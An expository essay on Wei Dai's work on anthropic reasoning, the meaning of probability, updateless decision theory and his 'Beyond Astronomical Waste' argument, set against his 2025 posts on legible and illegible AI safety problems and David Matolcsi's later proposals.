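# Wei Dai on anthropics, probability and "Beyond Astronomical Waste"

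## What Wei Dai listed in November 2025, and the ideas needed to follow it

Wei Dai is a programmer and cryptographer who wrote the Crypto++ software library. In 1998 he proposed b-money, a design for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he also launched the "everything" mailing list that year, a forum for discussing the idea that all possible universes exist, and since 2009 he has written mostly on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

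Two questions recur in that work. One is what it means to give a probability to a possible world, especially if many worlds exist and a person may have copies in several of them. The other is how much value might lie outside the universe we can see, and whether anyone here could affect it. Both are on a list of problems in AI risk that Dai published in November 2025, prompted by a post from five days earlier.

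### The two posts

The earlier post, from 4 November, is Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so there is a high risk that they will deploy the AI, or allow its deployment, without a solution. Dai says legibility is a spectrum, but he uses two classes to keep the explanation simple. When a reader asked for examples, he gave two problems that most AI companies can see: AI models that express a desire for human extinction, and models that help with terrorism on demand. He had deliberately left illegible examples out of the post because he thought most readers would not understand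 them or would dismiss them as unreal, and the discussion would turn to the example.

Dai argues that if leaders wait only for the problems they can see, solving one of those removes a reason to wait. Suppose an AI has two open flaws and its makers know of only one. Fixing the known flaw would ordinarily take five years, but extra funding cuts that to three. The makers then release the AI two years sooner, which leaves three years instead of five to work on the other flaw. Dai infers that, for someone worried about human extinction or a comparable disaster, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders who understand the problem will wait until someone solves it.

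In a footnote, Dai considers a reply he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that the visible problems of current models may be prerequisites for harder, less visible ones, so working on them builds the skills needed later. Dai questions how much the harder problems depend on the visible ones, and asks whether some less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. His argument also assumes that leaders hold back because of the problems they see, which several commenters doubted.

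Readers kept asking which problems he meant. On 9 November he answered with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), an outline of his earlier posts and comments under four headings. The first, "Philosophical problems", has six entries:

- probability theory
- decision theory, which asks how a rational agent should choose
- "Beyond astronomical waste", which Dai glosses as the "possibility of influencing vastly larger universes beyond our own"
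- the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty, where logical uncertainty means not knowing something that calculation could settle, such as a distant digit of pi
- metaethics, which asks what moral claims are about and whether any are true
- metaphilosophy, which asks what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress

The second heading covers problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, including utilitarianism, Solomonoff induction, UDASSA and updateless decision theory (UDT). The third covers dangers from the interaction between human nature and AI design, for example that power gained through AI may corrupt the people who hold it. The fourth covers strategy, and its last entry is the problem of illegible problems.

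Anthropics, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists and observes what one does, has no entry of its own in Dai's list, but three other items involve it. The first is probability theory. Dai had described the difficulty there in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where one interpretation he considers is that a probability expresses a belief about which of many real worlds one is in. The second is UDASSA, a way of weighting individual moments of experience, which he seems to have first proposed on his mailing list in January 1999. The third is UDT, which he introduced on LessWrong in August 2009 and under which an agent chooses a policy without first working out which situation it is in. Dai lists both UDASSA and UDT, which are largely his own inventions, under the heading for ideas that have problems.

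Dai calls the list "a partial guide to problems that may need to be further legibilized", meaning that AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, their advisers (including future AI advisers) and the general public may not yet understand these problems well enough. He does not rank them or estimate how likely each is to end in catastrophe if nobody solves it, and in a note added to the earlier post he grants that some have become more legible over time. He is not hopeful that even the greatest plausible effort would make all of them legible to these groups. He suggests that it might do more good to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see. If they accepted that, they would have reason to think it very risky to deploy an AI just because the problems they can see have been solved.

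### Astronomical waste

The entry "Beyond astronomical waste" takes its name from an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He observes that stars are burning with nobody using their energy, which an advanced civilisation could have turned into worthwhile lives.

He addresses the argument first to utilitarians. The relevant version is total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the larger its sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when they live. A total utilitarian prefers a world of twenty billion people with a well-being of 3 each, which totals 60 billion, to a world of ten billion people with 5 each, which totals 50 billion. On this view, a happy life that never begins is a loss of value, even though nobody misses it.

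Bostrom bases his estimate of the loss on the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10^13. With computers built by advanced molecular nanotechnology, the resources of one star might support 10^42 operations per second, and a typical estimate for the human brain is 10^17 or less. Multiplying the operations per star by the number of stars and dividing by the operations per brain shows that 10^38 simulated people could be alive at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which he gives as about 10^29. For readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer, he also makes a more conservative estimate that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. The loss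 is then still more than 10^13 potential lives for each second of delay.

Bostrom argues that a total utilitarian should give reducing existential risk priority over faster technological progress, even though numbers like these seem to favor the fastest progress possible. By existential risk he means the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could move the date of settlement by years or decades. Suppose, for simplicity, that the resources stay usable for a billion years at a steady rate. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total. One percentage point of added risk that settlement never happens loses a hundredth of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom's own estimate is that reducing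 the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

The number of lives per second does not affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. Even if the estimate were a trillion times too high, that would be no reason to prefer speed. The conclusion does depend on a moral view that adds up welfare across people and does not heavily discount the future, though it still holds with some discounting. On a person-affecting view, under which we owe something mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, lives that never begin are no loss. Bostrom estimates that if nobody now living survives to see the settlement of space, extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but of the same general size as poverty or disease. If some people now living might survive that long, for example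 through a breakthrough against ageing, speed matters to them, and someone who holds this view has to balance it against safety.

Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) starts from the idea that other universes could have far more resources than ours, and that our decisions might influence what happens in them. If so, even all the resources of our universe may be a small part of what is at stake. How seriously to take such universes depends on how one assigns probabilities to them.

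### Weights on worlds

A prior is the set of weights a person gives to possible worlds before observing anything. After each observation, the person updates the weights by Bayes's rule, multiplying each world's weight by the chance of that observation in that world and then rescaling the weights so they add up to one.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times running. A fair coin does this with probability 1/8, and a two-headed coin always does. Someone who started with equal weights now gives 8/9 to the two-headed coin. Someone who started at 99 to 1 in favour of a fair coin still gives the fair one about 93 per cent. Both reasoned correctly from the same tosses, and they disagree only because their starting weights, or priors, differ. Past experience can supply a prior for coins, but not for entire worlds, because that prior is supposed to come before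 all experience.

One proposal is the universal distribution, or Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, reads a tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and whatever it prints is the history of a world. The tape starts with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^-n, which is 1/1,024 for a ten-bit program, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. A world's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that print it, and the shortest programs contribute most. If one world needs a program 100 bits longer than another does, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^30. Solomonoff induction means starting from these weights and updating them on what one sees, using Bayes's rule.

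This expresses the old preference for simple explanations in numbers. But as Dai notes in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, it leaves open which universal computer to use. The length of a program depends on that choice, and someone who has observed nothing yet has no evidence for picking one computer over another.

### Which one am I?

Indexical uncertainty is doubt about which observer, copy or moment one is, as distinct from doubt about what the world is like. A person can have it even with a complete description of the world. Suppose a machine scans a sleeping woman and makes two exact copies of her, memories included. The three wake in rooms that look the same from inside, but the original's room has a red outer door and the copies' rooms have blue ones. Each woman knows all this but doesn't know the colour of her own door. The natural probability for her to assign to blue is 2/3.

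In a variant, the machine first tosses a fair coin and makes the copies only if it lands tails. Philosophers have defended two ways for a woman who wakes to calculate the probability of heads. If waking is no evidence about the coin, because she expected to wake in either case, the probability stays at 1/2. If she instead gives equal weight to everyone she might be, it falls to 1/4, because there is one such person under heads and three under tails.

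Bostrom's simulation argument, also published in 2003, applies a count of this kind to the human race. Some civilisations may eventually have enough computing power to simulate the history of their ancestors, with conscious people in it. Let f be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that eventually run such simulations, and N the average number that each of those civilisations runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is fN/(fN + 1). If only one civilisation in ten thousand runs such simulations, but each of those runs a million, fN is 100 and the share is about 99 per cent. Bostrom argues that, in that case, anyone who cannot tell from the inside whether she is simulated should be about 99 per cent confident that she is.

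Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours reach the stage where they could simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that reach it care to do so, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. A base universe is one that runs a simulation and is not itself inside one. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai points out that Bostrom considered simulators who presumably live in a universe similar to ours, at a later date, but not simulators in much larger or richer universes.

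Such universes exist if the physicist Max Tegmark is right. Under his mathematical universe hypothesis, every mathematical structure exists as fully as our surroundings do, and our universe is one of them. No experiment has come close to settling this. Given an assumption like this, Dai thinks it likely that many computers across this multiverse are running our history, some of them in universes with far greater resources than ours.

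The hypothesis also makes it unclear what a prior means. People ordinarily take the weight a prior gives a possible world to be the chance that it is the only real one. If all possible worlds are real, the weights cannot mean that, and anyone who still wants to use probabilities has to explain what they do mean.

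## 1998 to 2026: what probabilities mean if every possible world exists

When Dai announced his mailing list in *ANNOUNCE* (1998), he invited subscribers to discuss what a reasonable prior would be for the universe one is in, and whether one should expect infinitely many observers before having seen anything. In April 1999, in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, he wrote to Bostrom that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, but that one can't then be equally likely to be any of them. With N observers in the same situation, the natural probability of being any one of them is 1/N. With infinitely many, equal probabilities can't add up to 1, because their sum is zero if each is zero and infinite if each is positive.

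UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", gives observer-moments unequal weights. An observer-moment is a piece of conscious experience so short that nothing in it perceptibly changes. The assumption is that one should think of one's present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, and the universal distribution sets the odds of the draw. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the list, treats each moment as a string of bits. The shorter the programs that print the string, the greater its weight, or measure.

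Finney suspected that for moments like ours, most of the weight comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks out the observer in it. Suppose the first part is 1,000 bits long, and the second is 200 bits for one woman and 210 for another in the same universe. The first woman's moment then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second's. The weights add up to a finite total however many observers there are.

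### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

The wiki page *UDASSA* quotes a comment by Dai saying that UDASSA was his main approach to anthropic reasoning "until I gave it up in favor of UDT". His arguments against it are older than UDT. He sent them to the list in September 2007 and later reposted them in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

In one thought experiment, a mad scientist has trapped a man in a computer simulation. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of the man. He then asks whether it landed on 0, and if the man answers correctly, the scientist supports the man's wife and children. The copies are identical and all give the same answer. If there are ten universes, one for each face of the die, the universe with a 0 holds 91 copies and the other nine hold one each, so self-selection gives a 0.91 probability that the die landed on 0. But "no" helps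 the family in nine universes and "yes" in only one, so Dai would answer "no". He concludes that what matters is the measure of the outcomes he cares about, which doesn't depend on how many copies of him each universe holds. Ordinary probabilities worked as long as nobody could copy minds, because the measure of a person's moments was proportional to the measure of the outcomes he affected.

A commenter replied that 0.91 may still be correct, because the family gets its money once per universe, not once per copy. The arithmetic supports this. If each of the 91 copies counts as earning 1/91 of the money, "yes" is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and "no" is worth 0.09, which is again nine to one in favor of "no". Another commenter doubted that UDASSA gives 0.91 at all, since a program needs about six and a half extra bits to pick out one copy among 91, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of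 about 91. Finney, however, held that copies do add measure. The example therefore shows that a probability about who one is does not settle a decision by itself, but it does not show that no such probability exists.

### Sleeping Beauty and the two anthropic rules

Most philosophers who write on anthropics have kept such probabilities and looked for the right rule for assigning them. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday; if it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. The problem is to find the probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

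Under the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom proposed in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Sleeping Beauty reasons as if she were a random draw from a population of observers, her reference class. If each waking counts as an observer and the class contains only the wakings in the experiment, every member has exactly her experience whichever way the coin fell. She therefore learns nothing about the coin from waking, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, as *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) defines it, her existence is evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely. In practice, she multiplies each possibility's prior by the number of observers in her situation. This gives 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

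The philosopher Adam Elga defended 1/3 with an argument that *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) endorses. The researchers could toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they need the result only on Tuesday. If they tell her it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday. The two tails wakings feel the same to her, so tails-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Tuesday. The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and each gets 1/3. Someone who starts at 1/2 for heads and splits the other half equally between the tails wakings moves to 2/3 for heads on hearing that it is Monday, which is odd if the fair coin is still to be tossed.

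Another weakness of self-sampling is that its answer depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose Beauty adds a million observer-moments from outside the experiment to her reference class. The chance that a random member of the class has her experience is now 1 in 1,000,001 under heads and 2 in 1,000,002 under tails. The chance under tails is almost twice as high, so her probability of heads falls to nearly 1/3, even though the coin and the experiment are the same.

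### Deciding for all copies at once

Dai had called the reference class a serious problem in February 2001, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, and proposed doing without it. He imagined an oracle, a machine with no consciousness that answers questions to achieve some goal. It finds every instance of itself, in any possible world, that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all those instances gave that answer, then gives the one with the best total result. Dai advised people to decide the same way. Someone offered a bet on a coin knows that she has instances in both heads worlds and tails worlds, and that she can't tell from the inside which one she is. She decides by considering what would happen if all of them accepted the bet.

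For Sleeping Beauty, this gives an answer once the terms of the bet are fixed. If she bets at every waking, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, she is equally likely to win $2 or lose $2 overall, because she wakes twice on tails. She therefore breaks even at the odds that match a probability of 1/3. If the researchers settle only one bet per experiment, she breaks even at the odds that match 1/2. The answer also depends on her aim. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) assumes that she maximises the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings, and finds that she then prefers the same strategy on waking as she would plan on Sunday.

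Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that she still has to know whether "I saw heads" or "I saw tails" has the greater measure, and that the ratio of the two measures works as a probability. Dai answered that a person can care about any property of the whole structure, so nobody has to use a particular measure. He added that anthropic reasoning cannot exist apart from a decision theory: "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions."

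UDT, which followed in 2009, turns this advice into a decision theory. The agent gives weights to possible worlds and chooses a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. In one of Dai's examples, someone is copied, and the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each must pick option A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. A copy that reasons only about its own choice has no reason to favour either option, but the policy "A if my number is 1, otherwise B" always earns both copies the $10. Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Sleeping Beauty, indexical uncertainty in general, and how to decide if all possible worlds exist. He had been thinking about copied minds since 1997, when by his own account he had no interest in AI.

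UDT has trouble with other agents that reason about it. Suppose two UDT agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One agent has to decide quickly, and the other has vastly more computing time. While working out the consequences of its options, the agent with more time may simulate the quick one and prove what it will do. Its best reply is then to defect. In January 2011 Dai sketched a fix called UDT2, in which an agent chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. He later wrote that he was not very happy with it.

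### Four readings of a probability

UDT still needs weights on worlds but does not define what those weights represent. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai discusses four interpretations he had held or considered.

- Only one possible world is real, and a probability is a belief about which. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, that we would have been very lucky to be alive given that most possible worlds are lifeless, and that we know nothing about the process that made one of them real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights.
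- All possible worlds are real, and a probability is a belief about which one I am in. Before any observation there seems to be no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights can't all be equal.
- All worlds are real to different degrees, and a probability measures how real each one is. It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and again we have no information from which to work out the degrees.
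- All worlds are real, and a probability measures how much I care about each. This is what the report calls the caring measure. It is also arbitrary which worlds I care about more, but Dai thinks that may be less of a problem, because people are allowed arbitrary values.

All four share a difficulty. A prior should express total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information. Dai argues that appealing to evolution doesn't remove the need for a prior. Evolution has built useful expectations into our genes, but we can trust them only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating, which itself requires a prior.

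He leans towards the fourth reading because it tolerates arbitrariness best. This reading works because decision theory uses a world's probability only to multiply it by the value of what happens there, and the product is the same if the probability measures how much we care about that world.

It also fits UDT, as the example of the coin that is either fair or two-headed shows. Suppose a woman cares equally about worlds with a fair coin and worlds with a two-headed one, and is choosing how to bet after three heads in a row. Her choice affects all the two-headed worlds but only an eighth of the fair ones, so the two-headed worlds count eight times as much. She therefore bets like someone who has updated to a probability of 8/9 that the coin is two-headed, though she still cares equally about both kinds of world. The two methods can give different answers if her choice after three heads also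 affects worlds where a tail came up, for instance because someone there is predicting what she would have done. Dai regards Bayesian updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations.

*Shock Level 5*, a 2010 LessWrong post, applies the fourth reading to a worry about very large worlds: if near-identical copies of me make every choice I don't, nothing I do seems to change anything. Caring weights address part of this worry because they let some worlds count for more than others even if every outcome occurs somewhere. Dai's 2001 procedure addresses the rest, because the person choosing decides for all the instances that reason as she does.

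### Does caring license wishful thinking?

In the comments on Dai's post, a reader asked why anyone who accepts the fourth reading should keep a prior that favours simple worlds. If no fact settles which worlds matter, the reader argued, it would be more pleasant to care only about those where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people do not care that way. He asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, since you win in some of them. If your behaviour would hardly change, he argued, you already care more about simple worlds. He attributed ordinary wishful thinking to a flaw in how brains work. Evolution made it rewarding to expect good things, he suggested, so people miscalculate what their own prior implies.

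The reader agreed that the lottery question was a good one, but thought there was still a fact about what he would experience. He had tried wishing when he was younger, and it hadn't worked.

Dai's reply rebuts the claim that the fourth reading would change how most people live, but it is no argument against caring only about the lucky worlds. Someone who does can calculate perfectly, buy the tickets and lose in almost all the worlds that other people care about. On this reading, any mistake is in that person's values.

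### Two faults in the universal distribution

If people care more about simple worlds, the universal distribution is the obvious way to define "simple" exactly. Dai described two faults in it in his 2007 post *against UD+ASSA, part 2*. One is that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary. The distribution's defenders reply that switching computers changes any weight by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. But a description that is 20 bits shorter on one computer than on another has about a million times the weight on the first, and a person who has to decide today may not have enough evidence to outweigh that.

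The other fault is that the universal distribution gives zero probability to any world that no program can generate, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. One such world would contain a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that tells, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Dai asks what we should think if an advanced alien civilisation, trustworthy in everything else, told us it had a halting oracle. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded that unless we are certain such oracles can't exist, we should not make this distribution the foundation of the multiverse.

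Dai tried a replacement that weights mathematical objects by the length of their description in set theory, which covers much more than computation. It still required choosing a set theory, and it excluded a device that could decide every statement of set theory. He also feared that people would program UDASSA into an AI, which would then be "forever stuck" with the idea that nothing uncomputable exists. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, found this mysterious, because even a very simple system of arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. That reply seems to miss the danger, since an AI could prove theorems about halting oracles and still give no weight to the possibility that one was in front of it. However many correct answers the oracle gave, some program with those answers built in would fit as well. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai gives such an agent as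 his example of a mind that may be highly intelligent but could never realise that its prior is wrong.

### Matolcsi's bets and simulators

David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, took up these questions in a 2026 sequence of LessWrong posts and credits Dai as one of the people whose work he builds on. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he looks for a definition of probability that works for every question and tries betting odds. Money is a poor stake because ten dollars paid out during hyperinflation are worth very little, so he tries betting chocolate instead.

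Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she chooses between two bets. One wins her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other wins her a piece if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh at each waking, falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she has no preference between the bets. Suppose two chocolates are worth twice as much as one, even though she forgets the first. Betting on heads then wins her half a chocolate on average. Betting on the random number wins her p/2 from heads and p from tails, when she wakes twice, for a total of 3p/2. The two bets are equally good when p = 1/3.

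Now suppose that eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is no better than eating it once. Betting on heads still gives her the experience with probability 1/2. With the random number, she has it at least once with probability p under heads and 1 − (1 − p)² under tails, which averages (3p − p²)/2. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.382. Matolcsi's intuition lies between the two views, because he thinks the second chocolate adds something but less than the first. The "probability" of heads then depends on how much a forgotten pleasure is worth. It also depends on how the random number is drawn. If the researchers drew one number for the whole experiment, someone who counts the experience once would arrive at exactly 1/2.

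Matolcsi also rejects defining probability by a formal prior. He repeats Dai's two objections and adds one that he credits to Christiano and others. The universal distribution gives weight to every program that produces a person's observations, including programs for universes where someone is simulating that person. We seem to live in the short period when a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Only a minute fraction of a universe's usable energy goes to brains living through such a period, whereas a mature civilisation could use a large fraction. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that it spends a billionth of its resources on simulating such brains would make simulated brains far more numerous than real ones. The civilisation's members could then choose what the simulated people see next, to influence anyone outside the simulation who relies on the prior for an important decision.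 If 99 per cent of the weight is on simulations whose makers always show rain, and the real chance of rain is 30 per cent, the forecast chance of rain is 99.3 per cent.

One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* doubted that the shortest programs look like a universe plus a pointer to a person in it, because the space of programs is vast and the best ones may be unintelligible to us. The commenter still thought distortion by simulators was plausible. For everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, Matolcsi still uses probabilities and assumes that he is not in a simulation.

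### OSAC and the Presumptuous Philosopher

Matolcsi's alternative, in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), is Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC), which develops Dai's fourth reading. A person cares about many distributions, each of which spreads concern over some set of worlds and moments. Each distribution has a weight that caps the value it can contribute. If a distribution over all of space and time has a weight of 2 per cent, filling the universe with joy achieves 2 per cent of everything the person wants, even if the universe turns out to have a hundred times as many stars.

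Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 per cent of his initial concern to distributions based on mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to other distributions, such as those that favour the most dramatic worlds. But he has little influence over the most dramatic worlds, because he sees no dragons and the objects around him obey simple laws. By his rough estimate, 99 per cent of his influence is over worlds that run on natural laws, so he can start from an unusual prior and still behave ordinarily.

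He tests OSAC on a version of Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Two theories seem equally good to scientists, and both posit a million real worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. Under theory A all of them can support life, and under B only one can, though B does not predict which. Self-indication multiplies the odds of A over B by a million because A has a million times as many inhabited worlds, which leaves B with a probability of about one in a million before any experiment.

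Under OSAC, Matolcsi asks how much of his influence lies in worlds where B is true. He uses six distributions, and their weights here are relative to the broadest.

| Distribution | Weight | Weight he can affect | Part of it where B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| All worlds of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All worlds of B | 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Inhabited worlds of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
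| Inhabited worlds of A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Inhabited worlds of B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

He can affect 1.2 in total, of which 0.05 depends on B, so he would bet as if B had a probability of 4.2 per cent. But he thinks that probably nobody can affect a noticeable share of all worlds when the empty ones are included. In that case the first three rows drop out, and B gets 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 per cent. In a second version, B predicts in advance the exact constant that scientists later measure. Self-indication gives B only 50 per cent, because each theory has one inhabited world that fits the measurement. OSAC makes B almost certain, which seems much more sensible.

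Matolcsi says the numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. His rule is that when a distribution is split in two, the parts together should weigh less than the whole. Under that rule, the second calculation can give B anything from almost nothing to just under 25 per cent. A commenter on *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* asked whether the framework would break down without the caps, since a theory with enough people in it could outweigh all the others. Matolcsi agreed that the caps are crucial.

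The main objection, made in the comments on the first post, was that the flaws Matolcsi had found in particular priors and bets do not count against probability itself. This seems right for the chocolate bet. Someone who holds that heads has a probability of 1/3 can explain the answer 0.382 by the low value of a second, forgotten chocolate, just as the earlier commenter could keep 0.91 for the die and still answer "no". The objection is weaker for the starting weights. The commenter accepts that formal priors are bad or at least incomplete, and says we are forced to rely on priors that come from our biology. Dai had considered this answer in 2009 and rejected it because it leaves evolution's own prior unexplained.

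## 2014 to 2026: the case for seeking influence over richer universes

Starting weights matter most when one possible world is vastly larger than the rest. In a post from 21 October 2014, listed on LessWrong's *Astronomical Waste* page, Dai asks whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. He notes that people once thought our universe might support unlimited computation. The best current guess is that life and computation must end after about 10^120 operations, far fewer than a universe without that limit could support.

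### A deal nobody made

Dai imagines two people making a deal before they know which kind of universe they live in. Both assign a probability of 1/2 to a universe limited to 10^120 operations and 1/2 to one that supports at least 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future. Eve cares only about herself, and mostly about the near future. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom is happy with these terms because $100,000 to improve the future of the large universe is worth far more to him than $1 million in the small one.

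Unlike Tom and Eve, most people are unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates decide after bargaining and voting. Dai saw that these delegates could make the same deal as Tom and Eve.

Suppose the utilitarian delegates assign a weight of 1 per cent to a universe worth 10^6 times as much as ours and 99 per cent to ours, which has a value of 1. One extra percentage point of influence over the richer universe is worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^6 = 100 to them, while complete control of ours is worth 0.99. They would give up all their influence here for that one point, or even for a hundredth of a point, which is worth 1.

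The delegates then learn that they live in the poorer universe. They never made a deal, but under UDT an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, and that policy includes the trade. A total utilitarian who accepts this should act as if the deal had been made and leave the resources here to other moral views. Delegates who care little about astronomical waste would then control Dai's own parliament, yet he found that he still seemed to care about such waste.

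Tom has an obvious reason to refuse, since the universe that was supposed to benefit him in return may not exist. He would then be giving up something real for an advantage in a merely possible world. Dai hesitated because the conclusion is counterintuitive, UDT may be wrong, and nobody knows exactly what it implies for humans. But he also saw a problem with forbidding such trades. Without them, a person may choose option B even though option A is at least as good according to every moral view she takes seriously.

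One commenter thought the imagined deal was unnecessary, because a philanthropist will spend more on the long term anyway if she learns that the universe is huge, and less if she learns that it is small. Her money does more good there in a huge universe. That explains why someone with mixed aims would move some money, but not why the utilitarian part of her should give up all its influence.

### The argument of 2018

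*Beyond Astronomical Waste* is addressed to utilitarians who reject the imagined deal. In its argument, the richer universes exist alongside ours, whereas in the deal they were alternatives that might have been real instead. The question is whether anyone in our universe can affect them. The argument has three premises.

The first is that much richer universes exist, which Dai takes from Tegmark's hypothesis. A commenter objected that the hypothesis doesn't imply that halting oracles exist, and that a version limited to computable universes excludes them. Dai replied that he meant the claim that all mathematical structures exist, including universes with halting oracles, even if ours has none.

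The second premise is that what happens in some of these universes depends on our decisions. If one of them is running a simulation of ours, Dai sees four ways out of it:

- exploiting a flaw in the software or hardware, which might even belong to a "natural simulation" that a very large universe happens to contain without anyone intending it
- exploiting a flaw in the psychology of the simulators
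- the simulators' altruism or other moral motives
- other motives of theirs, such as wanting someone to talk to or play with

He adds two ways we could influence richer universes without a simulation. The inhabitants of a universe with a halting oracle may ask the oracle a question whose answer depends on what we decide, and then act on the answer. Superintelligent beings may also work out our decisions by reasoning, much as anyone can tell that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding them.

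The third premise is that a superintelligence descended from us could find out which universes these are and what to do about them. It would first judge whether the project was advisable, then spend part of our universe's resources on the search and choose whatever had the best expected consequences there. Dai doesn't expect experiments to help at any stage. Our successors could miss the possibility, miscalculate its value, misjudge what is worth having in an unfamiliar world, or choose the wrong way out of our universe. Any of these mistakes might lose more value than our whole universe contains.

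One commenter objected that if most simulations are run by worlds like ours, as Bostrom's simulators are, we may have to go through many levels of simulation before reaching a rich universe. Dai answered that rich universes also simulate us directly, and that a decision made here is made in those simulations too. On second thought he agreed that the extra levels would increase the resources used, because our copies there would also make the attempt. A superintelligence could reduce the total by waiting, since worlds like ours presumably run large numbers of simulations only of historically interesting periods.

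### How much a richer universe counts

Suppose a richer universe takes 100 more bits to describe than ours. The universal distribution then gives it about 10^-30 of our universe's weight. If it has 10^60 times the resources, and value grows in proportion, it counts for 10^-30 × 10^60 = 10^30 times as much as ours. If nothing can be worth more than a million times what our universe is worth, the richer universe counts for only 10^-24 as much as ours. The caps in Matolcsi's OSAC have a similar effect.

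Without a cap, the calculation always has to include still larger universes. A short program can generate an enormous universe, just as a few symbols can express 3^^^3, so a few extra bits of program length can increase a universe's resources by a far larger factor than they reduce its weight. The St Petersburg gamble has a milder form of the same problem. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

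The answer also depends on whether the weights belong to universes or to observer-moments, as in UDASSA. If the richer universe has 10^60 times as many moments as ours, a program needs about 199 more bits to pick out one of them. That cancels the advantage in numbers, so the richer universe as a whole counts for about 10^-30 times as much as ours instead of 10^30 times as much. A commenter on the 2018 post similarly argued that if there is a measure of observers over all mathematical universes, ours may already have a fair share of it, which limits what a utilitarian can gain elsewhere.

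Dai replied that richer universes could be worth several orders of magnitude more even if value is bounded. He argued that, under many moral views in which concern is spread over regions of space and time, more than 99 per cent of a universe with only 10^120 operations would be empty of value.

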